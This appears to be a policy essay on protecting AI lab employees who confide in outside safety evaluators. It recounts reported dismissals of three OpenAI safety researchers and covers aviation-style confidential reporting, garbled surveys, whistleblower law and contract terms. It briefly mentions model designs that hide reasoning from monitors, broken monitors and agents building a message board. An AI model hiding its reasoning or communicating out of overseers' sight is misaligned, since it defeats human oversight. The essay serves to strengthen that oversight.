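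The evaluator could also join the lab, perhaps to run the monitoring team they used to assess, since they know its weaknesses well. They would also know which engineer on the team once admitted to marking a safety test as done when nobody had run it. The engineer told this to an outsider who had no say over anyone's career, and would now have to ask that person for a promotion.

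## The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI didn't name the three, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Free Press Journal, Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment.

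Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and had talked to outside evaluators as part of his job. The first reports didn't link the dismissals to that work. All three of the dismissed staff had also been speaking publicly about AI risk. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

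### The leak inquiry

The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is the Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

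Greenblatt was also working on the Hugging Face investigation, as a contractor for METR. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI's staff therefore had two different reasons to write to Greenblatt: the investigation, and Greenblatt's efforts to influence what kind of models the industry built. Permission to discuss one wouldn't necessarily cover the other, and a chat can easily drift between them.

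On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team questioned the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. They found some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

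Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing such information with anyone outside OpenAI. The table compares the reasons they say OpenAI gave them with OpenAI's own statements. It draws on Hindustan Times, Financial Express and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting.

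| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It hadn't approved Signal, but the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings |
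| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

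Wang's dismissal, as she describes it, had nothing to do with evaluators. OpenAI may have had different grounds for dismissing each of the three people, and could be right about one and wrong about another.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. It described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI had been developing its internal policies in real time. According to the letter, Korbak believed he was following those policies when he communicated with the evaluators. The letter also said Balesni had checked with his managers throughout his work on the monitoring proposal and had support from board members and executives.

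The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, so that staff wouldn't have to guess "where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

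The researchers made stronger claims in posts that accompanied the letter. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

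OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It told NPR that the researchers had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a later description of a "pattern of misconduct".

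In an internal memo that it shared with reporters, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. But thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence.

### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies and the circumstances of the dismissals, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. Greenblatt's name came out through the press and Balesni's account of the investigation.

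The public also doesn't know whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. If dozens of researchers sent outsiders disappearing messages and OpenAI fired only three of its most outspoken ones, its explanation would look weak. The explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI had also fired people with no interest in safety for similar conduct.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That reasonably explains why it hasn't told the public more, but not why it would give the researchers themselves so little detail, if their account is right. Korbak says he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when, and Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with its specific concerns. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal in 2024, and thezvi thinks this made the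 company look worse.

The disappearing messages would have been useful evidence for either side. METR presumably knows what Korbak told its team during the investigation, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. METR depends on OpenAI for access, so it has reason to stay quiet whoever is right. It has since hired Greenblatt.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom and why it was a fireable offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and for a promise that it wouldn't fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. In late November thezvi could still describe the grounds for the dismissals only as "some form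 of inappropriate sharing of information".

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI had assigned or authorised the work they were doing. Someone who believes they have permission to talk to an outsider has no reason to seek a whistleblower's legal protection first. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was also still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

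### What would follow from each account

If OpenAI's account is right, it fired three people for repeatedly mishandling secrets, and their work on safety didn't entitle them to an exception. Evaluators might benefit from strict enforcement, because a lab that can't trust its own staff with model designs is unlikely to show those designs to outsiders. OpenAI could also cite the case as a reason for lists of approved contacts. But the two sides would still disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the rules that applied in August, which shouldn't require it to reveal trade secrets or anything private about the three.

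If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI assigned Korbak to talk to evaluators and then used those conversations as a pretext to dismiss him. The consequences for embedded evaluation would be much worse, because a lab's permission to talk would give staff little protection if the lab could later call an approved conversation a breach of trust. Evaluators at OpenAI would have to assume that even employees on the approved list were holding back.

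Public criticism alone can't easily explain the dismissals. Wang says nearly 1,400 people signed the summer's petition for slower AI development, which KJZZ describes as coming from staff at several top AI companies. There is no sign that OpenAI has generally fired employees who signed it. The three stood out because they had also been central to the petition, the Hugging Face investigation or the push for a shared standard on monitoring. This fits both accounts, because people who often work with outsiders have more opportunities to break a rule about outside contact and to annoy their employer.

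There may also have been an honest misunderstanding. Balesni said part of him wished the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Security staff looking for a leak could have seen deleted messages to their main suspect and assumed the worst, while the researchers thought they were being careful. A misunderstanding would explain much of what is public, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that the breach went well beyond what the letter described.

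### Why staff could fall silent even if OpenAI is right

According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the three of them and to third parties. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on.

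These reports come from people with a grievance, and they don't show how common the fear is. In October thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff hadn't commented on the dispute. That could be a sign of fear, but even without it many people would avoid commenting publicly on a colleague's dismissal.

Staff could still become more cautious without being sure that the researchers are right. In the earlier example, telling an evaluator about a flaw is worth $20,000 on average to the engineer, and punishment would cost the engineer $1.5 million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of punishment is 1 per cent if OpenAI's account is right and 10 per cent if the researchers' is.

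| How likely the engineer thinks the researchers' account is | Overall chance of punishment | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $15,000 | Speak |
| 4% | 1.36% | $20,400 | Stay silent |
| 20% | 2.8% | $42,000 | Stay silent |
| 50% | 5.5% | $82,500 | Stay silent |

An engineer who is 96 per cent sure that OpenAI is telling the truth would therefore still say nothing. OpenAI would have to remove almost all of the engineer's doubt, and a general assurance that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns is unlikely to do that.

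Even an employee who has no doubts about OpenAI's honesty may not know how to stay out of trouble, because the public explanations don't make clear whether the main problem was using Signal, deleting messages, discussing a particular subject or something else. The easiest way to be safe is to avoid outsiders. An employee who has done nothing wrong may also not want a security officer reading their private messages.

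This silence could have serious consequences. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An evaluator would have wanted to know about that exchange, but any employee who described it would have taken a risk.

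Apollo could help show how widespread the fear is by reporting how many employees it approached and how many declined to talk. Readers could then compare, at least roughly, with August, when the nine OpenAI researchers whom METR and Redwood interviewed were forthcoming. However, OpenAI's choice of approved contacts could make Apollo's figures look better than they should.

### The researchers and the November agreements

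Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November. Thezvi reports that all three researchers nevertheless saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Korbak also objected that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a rewrite of NPR's report by the Russian outlet Pravda.ru. An auditor, unlike a contractor, should be able to investigate questions the client didn't ask. The complaint fits Goodfire better than METR, which can at least set its own priorities within its assigned training run.

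The November terms partly provide the clear rules that the letter requested. Employees on Apollo's approved-contact list know they may talk to Apollo, and putting formal conversations on record should reduce disputes about private channels. But Korbak lost his job even though OpenAI had approved him to talk to METR. To reassure staff, a list would also have to set out which subjects they can discuss and what happens if they make a mistake. Rules for the four assessors wouldn't have helped Balesni much either, because he was discussing a proposal with someone at Redwood, which isn't one of the four.

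## How people who talk to evaluators can be protected

Korbak had OpenAI's permission to talk to evaluators and still lost his job, so permission alone is not much protection. Staff are safer if nobody can tell who spoke, or if the people who find out can't punish the speaker. American aviation has combined both protections for fifty years.

### How NASA takes reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), recounts that United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hadn't known what to do with the information.

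The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme the following April, but pilots had a good reason not to use it, because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
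2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still in it.
3. NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter if the account is unclear.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter, without keeping a copy.
5. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. An airport becomes "ZZZ", for example.
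6. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes lessons from the reports for everyone in aviation.

NASA protects reporters better by returning the strip with their name on it than it would by promising secrecy, because it then no longer has the name. Boston College promised its interviewees confidentiality but kept recordings that a court could order it to hand over.

The stamped strip also proves that the reporter filed on time, which can spare them a penalty. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act if it learns about the same event in another way, perhaps from a controller. In that case it may record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

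- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the reporter was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation in the previous five years.
- The reporter sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These conditions give pilots a reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but offer nothing to those who broke a rule on purpose.

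NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives a total of more than 2 million reports since 1976, an average of about 40,000 a year. The same page also mentions hundreds of thousands a year, which can't have been typical. People clearly use the system, but the total doesn't measure how many crashes it has prevented. It also doesn't measure how common any hazard is, because some people report mainly to avoid a penalty. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA. The FAA is not a neutral judge of its own programme, but a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain.

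#### What an AI version would need

An evaluation organisation has no power to discipline a lab's staff, so it could collect their reports in confidence, as NASA does in aviation. NASA hides an airport's identity among thousands of others by replacing its name with "ZZZ". Removing names would protect lab staff less, because a lab will recognise a description of its own monitor and know which eight engineers work on it.

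A shared body could collect reports from every frontier lab and publish them in batches, without naming the labs. A lab might still recognise itself, but the others would learn what to check. This would partly make up for the restrictions that stop METR's team at Anthropic from exchanging findings with colleagues who know OpenAI.

The immunity is harder to copy. The FAA's promise binds only the FAA, and an AI engineer has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so the lab itself would have to make the promise. Many airlines run a separate programme with the FAA, and usually with a union, under which the company also agrees not to use a report to discipline the person who made it.

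Labs should also think carefully before copying aviation's exception for accidents. It makes sense in that field because official investigators can compel evidence after a crash. But a similar exception at OpenAI would have denied protection to the nine researchers who explained the Hugging Face attack.

### How false answers can protect true ones

An evaluator can't anonymize a conversation with someone they see every day. For some questions, though, they could use garbled reporting, a survey method in which a recorded answer doesn't prove what the person said.

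Suppose an evaluator asks a lab's staff, "In the past three months, has your team marked a safety test as done when nobody had run it?" The true answer is yes for 10 per cent of them. The survey software records every "yes" as "yes", but also turns each "no" into "yes" with probability 0.2. If everyone answers honestly, the share recorded as "yes" is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28

The evaluator knows how often the software changes an answer, so they can work backwards to the true share:

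(0.28 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.10

If the lab gets hold of the answers, it will see a "yes" beside the names of 28 per cent of staff. Only about 36 per cent of those people (10 in every 28) said yes. The software changed the others' answers from no to yes, so anyone accused can plausibly claim that theirs was changed. This works only if the software never stores the original answers and staff believe that it doesn't.

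The protection isn't complete. If a person's recorded answer is "yes", the chance that they reported a skipped test rises from 10 to 36 per cent. A recorded "no" is always genuine, so the lab can rule out anyone who has one.

The added answers make the estimate less precise, as the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) shows. If r is the share recorded as "yes", g is the chance of changing a "no" and n is the number of people who answer, the standard error is

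√(r × (1 − r) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − g)

| People who answer | Standard error with direct questions | Standard error with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 12.5 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

With 20 people, an estimate of 10 per cent could easily arise when nobody has seen a skipped test or when a third of them have. These figures treat the people who answer as a sample of a larger staff. Even if the 20 are the whole team, the changed answers alone produce a standard error of about 10.6 percentage points. Garbling could therefore help an evaluator survey a department of 500, but the evaluator would learn little from it about the eight engineers who run one monitor.

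The software could instead change a fixed number of answers. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues recommend this in their 2022 draft of *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* because it makes estimates more precise, but they acknowledge that it protects people less if the data leak. For example, if the software changes exactly two answers in a team of ten, a manager who knows this and sees three recorded "yes" answers can be sure that at least one person said yes.

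### The experiment in Bangladesh

The best evidence that garbling makes people more willing to speak comes from a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, whose senior managers suspected they knew about only a small part of the harassment in their factories. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024), interviewers phoned 2,245 workers at two of its plants and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The workers knew that senior management would receive the results.

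The economists randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of three changes to an ordinary survey:

- *Garbling* worked as in the example above, with a probability of 0.2. The interviewer explained that at least one in five answers would be recorded as "yes", so nobody who said yes would be the only one.
- *Rapport building* meant that the interviewer spent time getting to know the worker before asking about harassment. In a longer version, the interviewer also shared a related experience of their own.
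- *Fewer identifying questions* meant that the interviewer didn't ask for the supervisor's name or the worker's production line.

The table shows the share of workers who reported harassment in the ordinary survey and how many percentage points each change added to it. The economists corrected for the false answers before comparing the groups. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

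| Type of harassment | Ordinary survey | Garbling (95% interval) | Rapport building | Fewer identifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 (0.4 to 8.7) | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Physical | 1.5% | +4.4 (0.7 to 8.1) | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | +4.8 (1.0 to 8.6) | +1.9 | +0.5 |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled with garbling. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller, but all three intervals exclude zero. Neither of the other two changes had an effect clearly different from zero.

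The experiment measured what workers reported, but nobody checked whether individual reports were true. Some workers may have said yes too readily once it seemed safe. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that if a company used garbling for years, workers might begin to accuse innocent supervisors, and supervisors might punish suspected complainers more harshly. The secondary results are less stable. In the 2022 draft, asking fewer identifying questions seemed to increase reports of threats and physical harassment, but that effect is no longer clear in the later analysis.

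The rapport result suggests that being friendly is a poor substitute for making an answer safe to give. It doesn't show that trust is useless, because an embedded evaluator has months to build trust instead of part of a phone call.

According to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a company could fairly respond to garbled answers by sending a supervisor to training or reviewing their conduct more thoroughly. The company would need a separate investigation before firing anyone, because some of the reported supervisors are innocent. An evaluator could similarly use garbled answers to decide where to look. If the estimate for skipped tests is high in one department, the evaluator can ask for that department's test records without questioning anyone about their answer.

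But a survey covers only what the evaluator thinks to ask about. A survey about skipped tests won't reveal that agents have built a message board. Homewood and colleagues recommend both anonymous surveys and private interviews, and an evaluator needs the interviews to learn what to ask in the surveys.

#### Waiting for a second witness

Another way to protect someone is to hold their report until a colleague makes the same one. Economists call this an information escrow. An engineer could tell an evaluator about a broken monitor on condition that the evaluator does nothing until someone else reports the same problem, so that no one has to speak up alone.

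An escrow that held each report until a second one arrived would have left most victims in the Bangladeshi factories waiting. According to VoxDev, among production teams where at least one worker reported harassment, a second worker reported the same type in only 8 to 17 per cent of teams, depending on the type.

An escrow, which holds a report until someone else reports the same problem, might work better in a lab than it does for harassment, because several people usually notice a broken monitor, while a supervisor may harass someone in private. But the monitor stays broken while everyone waits for someone else to report it, so an escrow suits past problems better than current ones.

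### What whistleblower laws cover

If the lab works out who spoke, the employee may seek protection under whistleblower law. Most of these laws protect people only if they report to particular recipients, and American courts can apply those limits strictly. Paul Somers, a manager at the property company Digital Realty, said it had fired him for telling senior management about suspected breaches of securities law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't sue under the whistleblower provision of the Dodd-Frank Act because he hadn't reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

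An engineer who confides in an embedded evaluator could have the same problem. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Recipients it covers | Does it cover a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
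| EU Whistleblower Directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | The organisation's internal reporting channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Only if the organisation appoints the evaluator to run its internal channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and people working for the employer who can investigate or deal with the problem | Probably not |

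SB 53 also protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A report that a monitor was off for a week may not qualify. It might qualify if the lab had told the public that the monitor was always on, because the act bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

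SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, but reporting to an evaluator is not the same as using it. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in general when they report suspected breaches of the law. It too covers reports made to public bodies, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate.

The federal bill would cover disclosures to someone "working for the employer" who can investigate. A lawyer could try to argue that this includes an evaluator embedded at the lab. The argument would be strongest for an evaluator whom the lab pays, so staff might be better protected when they talk to a less independent evaluator.

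The EU directive goes further by letting a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble gives auditors as an example. If a lab appointed an evaluation organisation to do this, an employee's report to the evaluator would count as an internal report. The evaluator would then have to keep the employee's identity confidential and tell them within about three months what was happening with the report. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

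An engineer who wants legal protection in California could report the problem to a manager or the attorney general as well as to the evaluator. If the engineer later shows that the protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the lab to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, a manager who receives the report will know who raised the problem. The engineer can also consult their own lawyer first. Federal law lets people disclose a trade secret to a lawyer in confidence if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

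Legislators could close much of this gap by adding evaluators to the lists of recipients. They would need to include only evaluators whom the lab has admitted under an agreement. Otherwise, an employee could hand trade secrets to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator.

### What a lab could promise in the contract

Until the law changes, staff depend mainly on what the lab agrees to. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, in which the lab promises not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also suggest that the contract preserve any whistleblowing rights. These terms would protect evaluators, but employees who talk to evaluators need different ones.

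| Term | Route to harm it narrows | Cost to the lab | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access to staff | Identification from contact lists and requests for permission | Less control over secrets, and more staff time | Colleagues can see who talks to the evaluator |
| No record of who met whom | Identification from meeting logs | Less evidence when it investigates a leak | Door records, calendars and messages |
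| Separate storage and early deletion of notes | Access by the lab, courts and later employers | It can't check what the notes contain | The evaluator's memory, and notes that must be kept by law |
| No disciplinary use | Punishment after identification | It may have to keep someone it would rather dismiss | Other reasons for dismissal, real or invented |
| Notice of subpoenas | Disclosure before the employee can object | Little, apart from possible delay | The court may still order disclosure |

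Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall far short of this. They include a list of approved contacts and the recording of conversations, and Infobae reports that Apollo also has to work on OpenAI's equipment.

#### Open access without meeting logs

Opening access to the evaluator does little to protect a source's anonymity if the lab still logs meetings. In the earlier example, the log showed that Ana was the only one of eight possible sources who had met the evaluator that week. The same invented probabilities illustrate the effect of changing access, logging or both.

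| The lab's terms | Chance the lab would assign to Ana being the source |
|---|---|
| Contact list and meeting log | 86% |
| Open access, with a meeting log | 84% |
| Contact list, without a meeting log | 29% |
| Open access, without a meeting log | 12.5% |

In the row with open access and a log, all eight engineers are equally likely to be the source before anyone checks the log, and any of them might have had an unrelated meeting. But only Ana appears in the log, so she remains the obvious suspect. Removing the log helps her much more than removing the list, though removing both helps most.

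A lab can protect its files without logging meetings. Homewood and colleagues recommend an audit trail of what reviewers read, which would help trace a stolen document without recording who met whom. However, file records can still show when an evaluator suddenly became interested in a monitor. If a lab insists on logging meetings, the evaluator could hold a short routine meeting with every member of a team each week. For a team of eight, the log would then show eight names instead of one, though the meetings would take up all eight people's time.

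Under open access, the lab can restrict what staff discuss with the evaluator instead of who may talk to them. It might tell all staff in writing that they can discuss monitoring and safety tests with the evaluator without breaching their confidentiality agreements, but must not discuss customer data or the designs of unreleased models. Homewood and colleagues suggest this kind of clarification as a remedy for self-censorship. The notice should also name the channels staff may use, since OpenAI objected to Korbak's use of Signal.

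A missing record can also hurt an employee. Korbak might have defended himself more easily if he could have shown exactly when he talked to METR and about what. An evaluator could borrow NASA's solution by giving the employee a dated receipt for each conversation and keeping no copy. The employee could then show the receipt if the lab accused them of unauthorised contact. The receipt would have to describe the subject only in general terms, or it could expose the employee if someone found it.

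#### Notes that nobody can demand

Keeping notes about staff on the evaluation organisation's own systems stops the lab from reading them. The lab will worry that its secrets could leak through those notes. A compromise is to leave technical evidence on the lab's machines and let the evaluator take away only notes of what staff said, with no code or model details. The lab would have to trust the evaluator to leave those details out, because a lab lawyer who checked the notes would also learn who had spoken.

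Evaluators can protect sources further by storing names separately and deleting them once the records confirm what the person said. Deletion needs a regular schedule, because an organisation that expects an investigation can't suddenly start destroying files. In 2001 staff at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, shredded documents as regulators began to investigate Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. After the shredding, Congress made it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun.

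OpenAI faces an FTC investigation and a lawsuit from California, so evaluators there should get legal advice before deleting anything relevant to either. Evaluators can best protect the people who talk to them by never writing down their names, although a court can still ask evaluators what they remember. Deleting records makes a report harder to check later, so evaluators should keep the technical evidence behind a finding even when they delete the name of the person who led them to it.

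#### Making a ban on punishment count

A lab could promise not to use what staff tell an evaluator, or the fact that they talked to one, in decisions about discipline, pay or promotion. Like the FAA's rule, the promise would need exceptions, such as one for staff who deliberately give an evaluator secrets unrelated to the assessment. The lab could still act on evidence from other sources.

That last exception is open to abuse, because a lab that wants to dismiss someone can usually find another reason. American prosecutors face a similar restriction when they force a witness to testify in exchange for immunity. If they later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. A contract could put the same burden on a lab that dismisses someone soon after they talk to an evaluator.

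Employees also need a way to enforce the promise. If it appears only in the contract between the lab and the evaluation organisation, employees may not be able to sue over it, and the evaluator may be reluctant to sue a lab that controls its access. The lab should make the promise directly to its employees, or state in the contract that employees can enforce it.

Compensation could make the promise more convincing. In the earlier example, an engineer who was 96 per cent sure that OpenAI's account of the October dismissals was true faced an expected loss of $20,400 from speaking, against an expected gain of $20,000. Suppose the lab had to pay out $500,000 of the engineer's unvested shares if it couldn't justify a dismissal. Such a dismissal would then cost the engineer $1 million instead of $1.5 million, and the expected loss from speaking would fall to $13,600, making it worthwhile. An engineer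 who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the researchers' account was true would still face an expected loss of $28,000 and stay silent.

Some people might talk to an evaluator just to make themselves harder to dismiss. The lab could limit this by excluding from protection deliberate misconduct and any disciplinary process that began before the conversation. The FAA similarly doesn't waive penalties for people who broke a rule on purpose.

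#### Warning of a subpoena

If someone subpoenas an evaluator's notes, any employee quoted in them should get the same notice that Charnock and colleagues want for the lab. The notice should come early enough for the employee to hire a lawyer and ask the court to remove their name or limit who can read the notes. An evaluator who has deleted the names can't warn people individually, but could announce the subpoena and let staff come forward.

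Notice won't stop a court from ordering disclosure, and some orders forbid the recipient from telling anyone. If the lab is a party to the lawsuit, it can usually see what the evaluator hands over to the other side. A promise about storing the notes would not prevent that, so the ban on disciplinary use should also cover anything the lab learns through a lawsuit.

The lab itself could also promise not to demand the notes. That would prevent it from using a lawsuit to find a source, but the lab would give up evidence that might help its defence. It might accept a narrower promise, under which it could ask for the facts in the notes but not the names of the staff who supplied them.
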